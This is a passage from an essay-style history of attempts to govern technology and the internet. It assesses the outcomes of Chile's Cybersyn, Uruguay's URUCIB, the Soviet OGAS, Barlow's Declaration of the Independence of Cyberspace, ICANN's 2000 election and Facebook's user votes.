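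Medina stresses that the project was unfinished, and Beer did plan to install similar arrangements at every level. But this rule needed no new technology, only someone in Santiago to hold each message back for the agreed number of days, and nobody did. The forecast about power therefore failed, and the failure can't be blamed on the coup. Neither account describes officials using the early notice to bully a manager, so the harm may have been small. With delays of several days, officials also had little to gain from being first.

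The engineers had explicit instructions to draw up the factory models with workers' committees, but they often left workers out. Tomás Kohn, who modeled the textile industry, told Medina that engineers often treated workers with condescension, or ignored them and dealt with management. He later told Gómez-Venegas that the work took technical skill and also arrogance. The blog post *cybernetics and planned economies* (2018) quotes another engineer, from a New Yorker article by the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who said the process was "top down" and did not involve "speaking to the guy who was actually working on the mill". Espejo, by contrast, writes that engineers agreed the indicators with managers and workers. Kohn is the more believable witness, since his account reflects badly on himself.

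In at least one company, workers did gain something to bargain with. At Mademsa, which made electrical equipment, the government's manager, Raimundo Beca, reported that employees used the production indices to argue for bonuses and began to think more about collective output than individual results. Mademsa dropped the project when Beca left.

The training courses for workers' committees had barely begun when the coup came, so nobody knows what they would have achieved. Most workers never heard of Cybersyn. Beer's forecast about adoption failed in the two years it had, and the devolution of power he told his audience he was working for did not reach the shop floor.

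### Two founders, two lessons

The October strike pushed Beer and Flores in opposite directions. Flores became minister of economics, partly because of the telex network, and in that post he saw how little Cybersyn helped with the crisis. It measured the flow of materials and goods, but it could do nothing about runaway inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices, black-market hoarding or the growing chance of a military coup. He still thought it useful, but he no longer believed it could change Chilean society, and he drifted away from the project. In February 1973 Beer complained that their working relationship had almost completely collapsed.

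Beer had already sketched Project Cyberfolk, which would put a dial in a sample of Chilean homes so that people could show the government how they felt about a televised speech. The team built a few prototypes. By December 1972 he was drafting plans for distribution and consumption as well as production. He also wrote to Allende that workers should learn to make the factory models themselves instead of relying on experts.

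Beer's colleagues were mostly solving engineering problems. Kohn wrote to him in April 1973 that he had not met one manager who cared about the revolution in management, that few of the team understood it, and that people accepted Beer's work only as a way to make traditional management more effective. Kohn feared that the result might be more bureaucracy. Eight days later Beer finished a paper, "On Decybernation", in which he made the same complaint. He wrote that if officials took the tools and left out the reorganization, the result would be "an old system of government with some new tools", and that the tools could become instruments of oppression. He considered resigning.

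Stafford Beer had evidence that Cybersyn's tools could easily be separated from its politics. By his account, members of Chile's opposition parties wrote to congratulate him on the design, leaving aside the part about workers. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build something similar.

### What the coup leaves untested

In October 1972 Beer wrote that the aim was to bring Chilean industry to full capacity within a year. The coup came about a month before that deadline, but strikes, shortages and inflation had put the target out of reach long before. Several other claims were never tested: that a finished simulator would improve policy, that trained workers would use the operations room, and that factories would run better over several years with timely warnings.

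The critics' forecast also went untested. The magazine *Ercilla* had run an article on Mr. Beer's "Big Brother", and *Qué Pasa* had told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer. The officers who seized power in September 1973 were the sort of successors such critics might have feared, but they tried several times to understand the system, failed, and dismantled the operations room. This is weak evidence against the critics, because a system that processed twenty factories' figures several days late was of little use for surveillance.

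Shalizi guesses that if Allende's government had survived and the team had built everything it planned, Chile would have had a pioneering "dashboard", a display that tracks indicators and raises an alert when one of them changes. Who gained power from it would have depended on who saw the alerts and who could act on them. Uruguay later came close to testing this.

### Uruguay gets the dashboard

In 1985 Uruguay returned to democracy after twelve years of military rule, and the new president, Julio María Sanguinetti, took over an office with no computers. Ganón, an engineer who had read Beer's lecture on Chile ten years earlier, wrote to Beer offering him "a second chance in Latin America". Beer replied that he had been waiting twelve years for such a letter.

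The project, URUCIB, closely followed the Chilean plan. It had a data network, the viable system model, a management center in place of the operations room, and a program called Ciberfiltro, which used the same statistical filter as Cyberstride. By then, computers could pass data to each other without cards or queues. A dedicated PC did the filtering, and alerts went straight to the management center. The president could learn of events the day after they happened, as Beer had promised in Chile.

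Beer and Ganón's team disagreed over what to measure. Beer wanted every index to come from flowcharts of production, as in Chile, while the team also wanted figures from the central bank and the ministries. Sanguinetti had his own favorites, which he kept in a monthly folder: liters of milk delivered to the national dairy cooperative, cattle slaughtered, bus tickets sold in Montevideo, and cement used. He explained that, as a politician, he used them to see how people were living. Beer was delighted with that, but he lost the argument about flowcharts. In November 1987 he asked to be called a consultant instead of co-director and predicted that the project "will take many years to complete", but the team finished it the following August.

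Sanguinetti received the system on October 3, 1988, and used it until he left office. His successor, Luis Alberto Lacalle, used it for his whole term. Uruguay also supplied it to the province of Buenos Aires, the Argentine presidency, and Nicaragua, where it was still running in 2005. All this comes from Ganón's account of his own project, but the list of users is specific enough to check.

The forecast of what the system could do, which had half failed in Chile, came true in Uruguay within fifteen years, and presidents of different parties adopted the result. But the Uruguayan system did not include the devolution of power hoped for in Chile. Espejo told Ganón that he admired the achievement but saw it as an executive information system, a tool for informing the person at the top that did nothing to balance power between the government and companies. He was surprised that Beer had not insisted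 on that balance. Uruguay's experience shows that the filter works well without devolution, but not that devolution was impossible, because Sanguinetti never asked for it.

Espejo's consulting firm, by contrast, sold a version of the filter to companies such as Hoechst, Hydro Aluminium and 3M, and found that they wanted help understanding their own organizations more than they wanted the software. This somewhat supports his view that the five-level model was Cybersyn's real contribution, though these customers were managers of large firms and he was selling the advice.

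### The Soviet network that never got its money

The Soviet Union had more engineers and money than Chile, already had a planned economy, and did not have a coup. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network for managing the economy, which became known by its Russian initials, OGAS. He imagined a main center in Moscow, up to 200 regional centers and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices, all connected over telephone lines. Moscow would decide who could use the network, but authorized users could contact one another without asking Moscow each time.

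On October 1, 1970, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, declined to fund the plan. Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, the country's two most powerful men, were absent, and Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, spoke against it. The Politburo let the ministries continue with their own computer systems, and over the following years they built many that could not exchange data.

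In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), media historian Benjamin Peters attributes the refusal to competition among Soviet ministries, which fought over budgets and influence with few rules to restrain them. The usual explanations are that Soviet technology was too backward or that the state was too rigidly centralized to allow a network, but Peters argues that the state was nearly the opposite of centralized behind its official hierarchy. The finance ministry did not want a rival, the Central Statistical Administration, to control a system that would see everybody's figures. Managers and middle officials, who survived by bargaining and keeping some information to themselves, also had reason to dislike it. The American researchers who built the ARPANET in the same years had steady public funding and cooperated far better.

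Cybersyn avoided this obstacle at first because it was small. Flores told Medina that he had not needed to convince anyone, because the project cost little compared with the sums he controlled at CORFO. He could pay Beer, requisition engineers and offer a free telex machine to any manager who hesitated. This worked until the project needed people to behave differently, because money could not make managers take an interest in the scheme or engineers respect the workers. OGAS met institutional resistance before it was built and Cybersyn met it afterwards, and neither designer had a way to make the people who held power give some of it up.

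### Admirers and sceptics

Interest in Cybersyn has grown since Medina's book and Morozov's article, and Crooked Timber's *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer* notes another surge around the coup's fiftieth anniversary in 2023. The two sides agree on most of the facts, largely because they take them from Medina, but they disagree about what Cybersyn is an example of.

Medina, Espejo and Morozov each make an argument about Cybersyn that does not depend on it having run the economy. Medina, who documents most of the failures described above, values the project as proof that a political experiment can produce new technology that other societies would not have thought to build. Espejo defends the viable system model and regards the flaws in the room and the software as beside the point. The blog post *Dark Tech and Project Cybersyn* reports from an interview that Morozov's lesson is about technological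 sovereignty, because a country that depends on foreign suppliers for its technology is vulnerable. Chile's shortage of computers and credit supports this view.

Shalizi disputes the claim that Cybersyn planned the economy, or could have. He points out that Cyberstride reported that something was wrong at a factory and left managers and officials to find another supplier. It could not decide what each factory should make or who should get the steel, as a planning system or a market must. He calls the description of Cybersyn as a decentralized planning system "nonsense", though he also considers the team's work "remarkable enough to need no exaggeration". The record supports him on the narrow question of what Cybersyn did.

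In *Designing freedom*, Lehto and Paniagua (2025) pair Allende's cybernetics with the free-market program of the Pinochet dictatorship that followed, calling them "twin experiments". Admirers usually present the two as opposites, and the difference mattered to the Chileans who lived through torture and exile under Pinochet. But the comparison has some force, because in each case a small circle of experts with foreign mentors designed a new economic order for everyone else and described it as freedom.

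Some of the scepticism comes from the left. Figueroa (2023), in *The Political Sins of Cybernetics*, praises Medina's history but is tired of the "retrofuturist hype" among young radicals, which he admits he once shared. A few recent admirers now make more careful claims. *Other worlds* (2025) uses an AI model to write imaginary five-year plans for a Chile in which Cybersyn survived, and presents them as inspiration, not as evidence that a planned economy is viable.

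## The 1996 Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace

Unlike Beer, who needed a government to pay for his system and install it, John Perry Barlow asked governments only to stay out of cyberspace and told them they had no real choice.

### A deadline at a party

On February 8, 1996, President Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which mostly loosened the rules for American telephone companies. Its Communications Decency Act made it a crime to put "indecent" material online where minors could see it. Barlow was in Davos that day for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting, which had invited a few internet people as curiosities. He owed a short text to the book *24 Hours in Cyberspace*, and he wrote the Declaration for it between dances at the closing party. He later told the Freedom of the Press Foundation that he had written things he might not have written "in a cold, gray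 dawn". Mike Nelson, the Clinton administration's main official on internet matters, secretly agreed with Barlow and helped him write it.

The next day he emailed *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) to his friends, with a covering note complaining that the new law would fine people $250,000 for writing "shit" online or for discussing abortion openly. The law was about what minors could see, so this was an exaggeration, but not a large one, because writers on the open internet of 1996 had no good way to keep minors out.

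The book's editors found the text too controversial to print, but it spread online. Barlow remembered at least 10,000 websites carrying it within a month. Andrew Keen, in Engelsberg Ideas' *John Perry Barlow and the struggle for the independence of cyberspace*, gives lower early figures, with 5,000 sites by May and 40,000 by the end of the year. These were large numbers when only about 16 million people were online.

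### What Barlow claimed

Most of the text is rhetoric, but it contains at least seven claims that someone could check:

- No enforcement (power). Governments have no sovereignty online and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear".
- Failing borders (power). The "guard posts" that China, Germany, France, Russia, Singapore, Italy and the United States were putting up might work for a short time, but not for long.
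- Law without a grip (institution). Legal concepts of property, expression, identity and movement do not apply online, because they are based on matter and "there is no matter here".
- A social contract (institution). Users will identify real wrongs and deal with them by their own means, and a form of government will emerge from ethics and enlightened self-interest.
- Open entry (adoption). Everyone may enter, without privilege or prejudice due to race, wealth, military force or birth.
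- Free speech (outcome). Anyone, anywhere may express any belief without fear of being forced into silence.
- Free copying (capability). People can reproduce and distribute whatever the mind creates, without limit and at no cost.

Near the end, Barlow claimed that the people of cyberspace would be immune to governments, but conceded that "we continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". Every user has a body and every company that runs a website has a bank account, so his claim about enforcement depended on whether governments could connect online activity to a person or firm they could reach.

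### Why laws stop at borders

Barlow gave little argument for any of this, but the American lawyers David Johnson and David Post made one in *Law And Borders* (1996). They gave four reasons why laws normally stop at a country's borders, and argued that the internet was undermining all four. The law professor Jack Goldsmith answered them in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998).

One reason laws tend to stop at national borders is that governments need power over people to enforce them. The United States doesn't impose its trademark law on a Brazilian business in Brazil, partly because it would have to seize control of people there. Johnson and Post argued that online messages cross borders undetected and in volumes that no customs service can inspect, so border controls would probably fail, except perhaps in a country willing to give up world trade. Goldsmith replied that governments didn't need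 to stop messages at the border. They could regulate people and equipment at home, as they had long done with foreign radio and television.

Another reason is that the effects of an action are usually strongest nearby. A sign over Jones' Restaurant in Rio de Janeiro takes no customers from a Jones' Restaurant in Oslo, but a web page is available everywhere at once. If Minnesota may regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans can open it, then Singapore and Iraq may regulate American sites for the same reason. Goldsmith accepted that jurisdictions overlap but denied that this was new. By the middle of the twentieth century, courts had given up the idea that only one law could apply to each event. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California*, for example, the Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers whose conduct was legal in England, because it had substantial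 effects in the United States. A country may claim authority over the whole world, but it can enforce its law only against people it can reach. Most people who publish a web page have no money or presence in Singapore and can ignore its laws.

The third reason is legitimacy. People should have a say in the laws that bind them, and no country's voters have a better claim than any other's to make rules for a worldwide network. Johnson and Post went so far as to write that Minnesota could not prohibit a Ponzi scheme on a Cayman Islands website, even if Minnesotans used it. They expected system operators to deal with fraud themselves, since operators had an interest in keeping their territory safe. Goldsmith's best reply is that online communities can make rules for members who consent to them, but much online conduct harms outsiders. A novelist whose book someone uploads, or a person defamed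 in a chat room, has not consented to those rules. Most countries do not let people contract out of certain laws, because those laws protect third parties.

The last reason is notice. Travelers can see when they cross a border and know the rules may change, but web users often have no idea where a site is. Johnson and Post thought the password screen was a better border, because someone logging in to CompuServe, an early online service, knew its terms applied. Goldsmith answered that websites could already ask visitors where they were, and that doing so would get cheaper and more reliable. Newspaper publishers already faced a similar requirement, since they had to know where their papers were sold.

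Johnson and Post wanted a country's courts to defer to online rules much as they defer to foreign law or let churches and clubs govern themselves, as long as those rules did not damage the "vital interests" of people outside. But governments would decide what their vital interests were, and they have tended to claim many. In *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"* (2002), Post replied that scale matters, because a world where almost every transaction crosses a border is different from one where a few do. That is a fair point about whose law ought to apply, and lawyers still have no simple answer to it. But it gives no reason to think that governments would be unable to act.

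### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, doubted that cyberspace needed its own law. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), he recalled a dean who was proud that his law school had no course on horses. Easterbrook argued that even though some cases involve horse sales or people kicked by horses, students learn more from general courses on contracts and injuries. He advised working out a sound law of intellectual property and then applying it to computer networks, and letting people make their own bargains where nobody knew what was best.

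He also warned that lawyers' predictions about technology were usually false and that his own were worthless, but he still predicted that China "must follow the international consensus if it wants access to other nodes."

### How a government reaches a foreign website

Goldsmith's article contains most of the methods that governments have used since:

1. If the foreign company has an office, staff or money in the country, a court can fine it or seize what is there.
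2. If it has nothing there, the government can order local companies to act, for example by making internet providers block the site or payment firms refuse to deal with it.
3. The government can also punish its own residents for using the site.
4. A court can ask another country to enforce its judgment or extradite the owner. This seldom works when the owner's own country considers the conduct legal.

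None of these is perfect, and Goldsmith did not think they had to be. Burglars crack safes and fifteen-year-olds get into bars with fake IDs, but safes and age limits still have an effect. A regulation works if it makes the forbidden thing expensive or troublesome enough that most people don't bother.

Germany had already used the first method weeks before Barlow wrote his Declaration. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute CompuServe, which had staff and servers in Germany, for carrying discussion groups with illegal pornography. CompuServe could not block the groups for Germans alone, so it blocked them for its customers worldwide. The case showed that one country could censor everybody, as opponents of regulation often pointed out, but it also showed that a government could make an online service obey. CompuServe then looked for ways to filter by country, and prosecutors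 later indicted one of its executives for not filtering.

The French case against Yahoo tested the claim more directly. Two French groups that campaign against antisemitism and racism sued over Nazi memorabilia on the auction pages of Yahoo's American site, which anyone in France could open. Geist's *Is There a There There* quotes the May 2000 order in which Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez told the company to "dissuade and make impossible any access" to those auctions. Yahoo argued that it could not tell which visitors were French. The judge appointed technical experts, who estimated that Yahoo could locate about 70 percent of French users from their internet addresses. In November he gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day. In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions altogether.

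Yahoo said it had changed its policy for its own reasons, and it never paid the fine. An American judge ruled in 2001 that the order was unenforceable in the United States, although an appeals court threw out that ruling in 2006. So the French court did not simply force a California company to comply. But Yahoo also did business in France, and the experts had found that websites could usually determine where their visitors were. Johnson and Post's argument about notice had depended on websites being unable to do this.

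China went further. By 1998, Goldsmith reported, it was already sending internet traffic through central servers with filters and making local providers install filters too. It became the world's largest exporter of goods while keeping that system. This counts against Barlow's claim that the guard posts would soon fail, Johnson and Post's exception for trading countries, and Easterbrook's one prediction. Barlow argued in 2016 that the Chinese government wanted its smartest people to be able to talk to foreign ones and was slowing the flow of information only enough to prevent an uprising. He may well be right about its motives, but a government that can choose how much information to let in has not lost control.

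Enforcement has since become routine. In 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its law on dominant platforms, and fined X €120 million under its law on online services. All three are American companies with too many European customers to leave the market. Lawyers still use the territorial framework that Barlow thought obsolete to decide who may sue whom. Courts require some connection to their own territory before they take a case, and according to *Jurisdiction over Ubiquitous Copyright Infringements* (2026), they look for the same things as before, such as where the parties live, where the property is and where somebody acted.

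Barlow's claim that governments had no means of enforcement therefore failed, though it still partly holds for people with technical skill and no assets abroad. In 2016 he wrote that anyone "reasonably savvy technically" could still say what they liked without fear of reprisal, but that is a much smaller group than the Declaration's "anyone, anywhere".

### Lessig's forecast, and the return of the age check

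Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, agreed with Barlow that governments had trouble controlling the internet of 1996, but he didn't think this would last. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), he argued that cyberspace has no nature of its own, because it consists only of software and hardware that people built and could build differently.

Lessig explained the mechanism in an essay for Harvard's alumni magazine, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000). The internet's basic protocols move data without checking who sent it or what it contains, so a government cannot easily find the speaker or recognize the speech. But companies were adding layers on top. Some certified facts about a user, such as being over 18 or American, and others rated content. Businesses wanted both for their own reasons, mainly secure payments, but once the layers existed,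 governments could use them too.

Lessig traced the idea to two science-fiction writers, Vernor Vinge and Tom Maddox, who spoke at a conference in the spring of 1996, shortly after Barlow's Declaration appeared. Vinge imagined a government that enforced its laws through chips in everything, and Maddox imagined an alliance of government and commerce. Lessig thought the future would combine the two, with commercial technology doing most of the controlling and the law backing it.

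In *Reno v. ACLU*, decided in June 1997, the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules that had provoked Barlow. It reasoned in part that websites at the time had no workable way to tell adults from children, so a rule meant to protect children would also block speech that adults had a right to hear. Keen thinks that the rules would have fallen without any manifesto, and that Clinton probably knew it. In either case, the Declaration's best-known victory came from a government institution, a court applying the American constitution, and not from users evading the law.

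By 2025, companies were selling age checks to websites. That June the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Britain began to enforce a similar duty in July, and in December Australia required large social networks to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Lessig had also written that a well-designed check could prove that someone was an adult and reveal nothing else, while a bad one would disclose everything on the person's ID card. He did not predict which design would become standard, since he thought it depended on whether customers or lawmakers demanded privacy.

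Johnson and Post wrote that a determined user could make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Within days of the British rule taking effect, apps that do this were among the most downloaded in the country. Johnson and Post were right about determined users, but as Goldsmith argued, a rule can matter without stopping them.

### Copyright: leaking, but afloat

Barlow had made a more precise forecast about property two years before Davos, in the essay where he called copyright a sinking ship. He argued that the law had always protected the bottle and not the wine. Nobody could own an idea, but books were hard to print and pirate printers were easy to catch. Digital copying removed the need for the physical object that the law had protected. When he asked audiences who had no unauthorized software on their computers, no more than a tenth ever raised their hands. He wrote that intellectual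 property law "cannot be patched, retrofitted, or expanded" to cope, that its collapse seemed inevitable, and that perhaps nothing legal would replace it.

Jessica Litman, a copyright scholar at the University of Michigan, checked this forecast twenty-five years later in *Imaginary Bottles*. She found that record companies, film studios and publishers had first tried to make new bottles by persuading Congress in 1998 to outlaw the breaking of copy protection, then waiting for engineers to invent protection that worked. Outside video games, the engineers never did. Instructions for breaking copy protection are easy to find, and several large media companies no longer bother with it. Barlow was right about this, but Lessig was wrong, at least about music, since he had offered the recording industry's new protection standard as an example of how commerce would build control into code.

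Copyright owners then found a legal argument that served them better than encryption. American law defines a copy as a material object, such as a book or a disc. The owners argued that a file in a computer's working memory also counts, and some courts agreed. Since nobody can read or play a digital work without loading it into memory, every use then needs the owner's permission, and the owner can attach conditions. Someone who buys a paperback may sell it secondhand, but someone who buys an e-book usually has only a license and may not. Litman concludes that copyright owners, whose industries report record earnings, now have more legal control than they had over physical objects, though not always more control in practice.

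Illegal copying also became less attractive. Zittrain, in *John Perry Barlow's Call for Persuasion over Power*, describes how the industry proposed drastic measures, such as making every recording device block marked songs and films. Most of these proposals failed in Congress, and the industry gave up suing individual downloaders. Most people stopped copying because a handful of streaming companies offered nearly everything for a subscription. Artists are generally no better off than before.

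Barlow was right about free copying and right that creators would struggle to get paid, but wrong that the law would collapse. He had written that when law and custom diverge, "it is not society that adapts", but in this case both changed. Zittrain notes that *Wired* now keeps the authoritative version of Barlow's essay behind a metered paywall.

### The rules that emerged

Barlow's social contract held only in part, as he had conceded by 2016. Johnson and Post's version is easier to assess because they said who would govern. They pointed out that system operators could banish users, a powerful sanction, and reported that operators had begun to agree that rules should come from principled discussion rather than from "whoever has control of the power switch".

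Private rules did spread across the internet, and banishment is still the main penalty. But the owners of the largest services write the rules. Zittrain finds that communities of art and learning still thrive, though most are small and closed to outsiders. He thinks the big sites are about as community-driven as Main Street at Disney World, and he notes that users who feel wronged now ask the companies to step in.

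Johnson and Post did better with internet addresses. They expected a worldwide authority to take over the naming system, because no country's trademark office could sensibly run it. ICANN took on the job in 1998, and since 1999 a trademark owner anywhere has been able to challenge a web address through a single arbitration procedure. Everyone needed the same answer in this narrow field, because two companies cannot use the same address. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN board member, observes in CircleID's *25 Years of John Barlow's Declaration of Independence in Cyberspace* (2021) that governments sit on an advisory committee at ICANN and cannot bind its board. In 2005 the member states of the United Nations agreed that companies, engineers and civil society should share in running the internet. He describes the result as governance by government and the community together, whereas Barlow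 had expected only the community.

The promise of open entry was also partly kept. According to Keen, nearly five billion people were online a quarter of a century after Davos, which left about three billion offline. Those online can publish to the world for almost nothing, which only about 16 million people could do when Barlow wrote. Critics of the Declaration tend to pass over this huge change quickly. Strong encryption has also lasted. Barlow remarked in 2016 that even the National Security Agency was calling for more of it, to protect American systems from foreign attackers.

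In many countries, people still cannot speak online without fear. Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries on internet freedom, reported in 2025 that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row. In most of the 72 countries it covered, the authorities had arrested people for what they wrote online. Encryption can hide a message in transit, but it does not protect people who publish under their own names.

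### The part of the law that nobody noticed

The Communications Decency Act also contained Section 230, under which an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. A newspaper that prints a libelous letter can lose a lawsuit over it, but a website that carries the same letter generally cannot. The service may remove posts without becoming liable for the ones it leaves up. Barlow did not mention Section 230 in the Declaration or the covering email. The Supreme Court later struck down the Act's indecency rules but left Section 230 in place.

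Engelsberg Ideas quotes the technology writer Larry Downes saying that there would have been no social media without Section 230. That is hard to prove, but the section clearly made it much safer to let strangers publish. So much of the freedom people came to associate with cyberspace rested on an act of Congress, signed the same day Barlow declared that governments had no sovereignty there.

Jovan Kurbalija, who directs the diplomatic training body DiploFoundation, goes further in CircleID's *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance* (2026). He argues that the myth of a separate cyberspace gave ideological cover for exceptional legal treatment of internet companies around the world. A strong version of this claim does not fit the dates, because Congress passed Section 230's immunity a week before Barlow wrote the Declaration. Legal treatment also differed between countries.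 According to Keen, European companies faced tighter libel laws than American ones and fell behind them partly for that reason. The Declaration did not produce Section 230, though it may have helped the law to last.

### Barlow's reviews and the thirtieth anniversary

By 2004 Barlow was explaining his earlier optimism by saying that "we all get older and smarter", according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (2015). He gave a fuller account on the Declaration's tenth anniversary, in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006). He regretted the pompous style but found little of substance to retract. He admitted that he had pictured people like himself, not Osama bin Laden, using the internet against the state. He also thought that libertarians like him had been too optimistic about human nature. If his hopes failed, he expected software monopolies to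 be one of the causes.

In the same 2006 essay, Barlow forecast that his 1996 predictions would "seem more accurate in another 10 years". Ten years later he judged that the Declaration held up, but he also described the struggle between control and openness as a "dead heat" that had not moved in that time, and said he had expected roughly this. A dead heat matches neither his 1996 claim to governments that cyberspace was naturally independent of them nor the improvement he forecast in 2006.

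The assessments of 2026 were mostly harsher. Kurbalija mainly objects that "there is no cyberspace", because every post and email physically takes place in cables and servers under the jurisdiction of one of 193 countries. This is true, but Johnson and Post had already accepted that internet users are real people in real places. They argued that people could no longer tell from location which law to apply. Goldsmith answers them better by arguing that governments can act on those users and on the companies that serve them.

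Kurbalija also writes that time has proved Easterbrook right, which is half true. Ordinary laws on fraud and libel apply online, and no separate legal system grew up there. But Easterbrook doubted that lawmakers should write special rules for computer networks, and they have written many, including Section 230, the 1998 ban on breaking copy protection, and the new age-check requirements.

ECAEF's *Cyberspace at thirty* (2026), from a free-market foundation, is more sympathetic. It calls the Declaration a triumph of spirit and credits Barlow with giving the internet its founding myth and the protests of 1996 their language. But it also says the Declaration failed in practice, with cyberspace becoming a "corporate protectorate". It says Barlow expected governments, not corporations, to threaten freedom. That fits the text he wrote in Davos but not his 1994 essay, which warned that the greatest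 threat to liberty might come "not from government but from corporate legal departments". He meant the lawyers of record companies and publishers, who sued many of the companies that came to set the rules for online speech, including Google.

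## Letting users govern: ICANN's election, Facebook's votes and The DAO

Barlow promised that the people of cyberspace would write their own social contract, but he didn't say who would vote on it or whether anyone would have to obey the result. The nonprofit ICANN, Facebook and the programmers behind The DAO each had to settle those questions to hold votes between 2000 and 2016.

### A worldwide election for five seats

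ICANN took over the coordination of internet names and addresses from contractors of the American government. It had no obvious right to make rules for people in other countries, and its founders hoped to earn that right by giving users seats on the board. InternetNews' *ICANN Passes New Bylaws to Answer Critics* lists the early commitment that ICANN would have members and that an "at large" group of them would elect some directors. The original plan gave this group nine seats. By July 2000, before anyone had voted, the board had cut the first election to five of its nineteen seats and ordered a study of the whole idea.

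*The End of the Experiment* (Palfrey, 2004) describes the rules of ICANN's election. Anyone with internet access could register on ICANN's website between February 25 and July 31, 2000. To check that each member was a separate person, ICANN mailed a PIN to each applicant's home, and members had until September 8 to use it to activate their vote. From October 1, they had ten days to rank the candidates in their own region. If nobody had a majority of first choices, the weakest candidate was eliminated and that candidate's ballots went to the voters' next choices.

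Many people had doubted that anyone would care about domain names, so the board required at least 5,000 members before the election could go ahead. ICANN (2000) announced at the end of July that more than 158,000 people had registered, on a system built for fewer than 10,000. The server was overloaded in the last days, and an unknown number of people, quite possibly thousands, were unable to register. Fewer than half of those who registered activated their membership, according to ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000), and fewer than half of the activated members voted.

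| Region | Registered | Activated | Voted | Turnout of activated members | Winner and first-choice votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 315 | 130 | 41% | Nii Quaynor, Ghana (67) |
| Asia and Pacific | 93,782 | 38,246 | 17,745 | 46% | Masanobu Katoh, Japan (13,913) |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,442 | 11,309 | 48% | Andy Mueller-Maguhn, Germany (5,948) |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,548 | 1,402 | 40% | Ivan Moura Campos, Brazil (946) |
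| North America | 21,596 | 10,632 | 3,449 | 32% | Karl Auerbach, United States (1,074) |
| Total | 158,593 | 76,183 | 34,035 | 45% | |

About one in 11,000 of the world's roughly 375 million internet users voted. Each region had one seat, so a ballot cast in Africa counted as much as 136 cast in Asia.

Auerbach and Mueller-Maguhn, who won in North America and Europe, were long-standing critics of ICANN's management, and ordinary members had nominated them. ICANN's own nominating committee had put forward the other three winners. Candidates complained that they could not campaign properly because ICANN, citing privacy, refused to tell them who the voters were (HPCwire, 2000).

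The Carter Center (2000), which normally observes national elections, sent observers to ICANN's election and judged it "reasonably free, open, and competitive". It found no sign of vote manipulation. Its main complaints were the overloaded server and the PIN letters, which arrived late or not at all in countries with poor postal services. ICANN had shown that a small organization could run a worldwide election online, as the believers had predicted.

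### Why ICANN dropped the vote

The At-Large Study Committee, led by former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, carried out the study that the board had ordered. Its *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) rejected another vote by email users. Email addresses are free, so one person can have dozens, and the committee had found no purely online method that gave "even moderate confidence" against fraud or capture. Checking people by post was expensive and excluded those with slow mail. The committee also worried about capture by a single country. It proposed that only domain name owners should vote, that they should pay a fee, and that they should choose six of nineteen directors.

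Stuart Lynn, ICANN's president, wanted no election. In ICANN's *President's Report* (2002) he called the idea "noble but deeply unrealistic". The world had no electoral roll and no consistent way to verify who people were, and he did not see why a small technical body should create them. He thought governments had a better claim to speak for the public than "a few thousands of self-selected voters". The elections had also taken up much of ICANN's time and money. At its March meeting the board agreed, and ICANN's *ALSC Report and At Large* (2002) records its concern about "an easily captureable pool" of voters whom nobody could verify. Auerbach, by then a director, wrote in his *Diary* (2002) that the directors had received most of the meeting's resolutions only hours beforehand and that the public had not received them at all.

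On October 31, 2002, ICANN's board adopted new bylaws that replaced direct elections with a nominating committee and appointments by the organization's internal groups. *ICANN approves new bylaws that eschew public elections* (Chiu, 2002) reported the vote as 15 to 3. The minutes (ICANN, 2002) list eighteen directors taking part, including all five whom users had elected, so at least two of those five must have voted to end the elections.

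Lynn's argument about fraud was reasonable, although nobody had found any in 2000. His argument about numbers was weaker, because 34,035 people had voted, and the committee that replaced them was far smaller and no more able to claim that it represented the world's users. Palfrey found that public comments on Lynn's reforms were almost universally hostile, and found no evidence that the board had taken them into account. He blames the failure on ICANN's job, which he thinks was too narrow and technical to attract the broad public it needed, rather than on the voting software. He also thinks that electing a quarter of the board was never going to make it legitimate, because the other directors kept the power to remove the elected ones. The study committee had seen this danger and recommended that changes to the structure require a supermajority. The final vote was five to one, so that rule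 would probably not have saved the elections.

### Facebook and the 30 percent rule

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and many users took the new wording to mean that the company would keep rights over their photos and messages after they left. It withdrew the change within days. Mark Zuckerberg then promised users a say over the rules, and Facebook added a procedure to its terms under which it would publish each proposed change for comment. If more than 7,000 users commented, it would hold a vote between the old version and the new. The result would bind Facebook if more than 30 percent of all active registered users took part, and otherwise it would be advisory.

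Facebook held three such votes. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* covers the April 2009 vote, the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reprints the company's figures for June 2012, and Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) gives the figures for December 2012.

| Vote | Voters | Active users | Share who voted | Voters needed to bind Facebook | What happened |
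|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | over 600,000 | 200 million | 0.3% | 60 million | Most chose the new terms, and Facebook adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | over 900 million | 0.04% | 270 million | 87% chose the old terms, and Facebook adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | over 1 billion | 0.07% | 300 million | 88% chose the old terms, and Facebook adopted the new ones |

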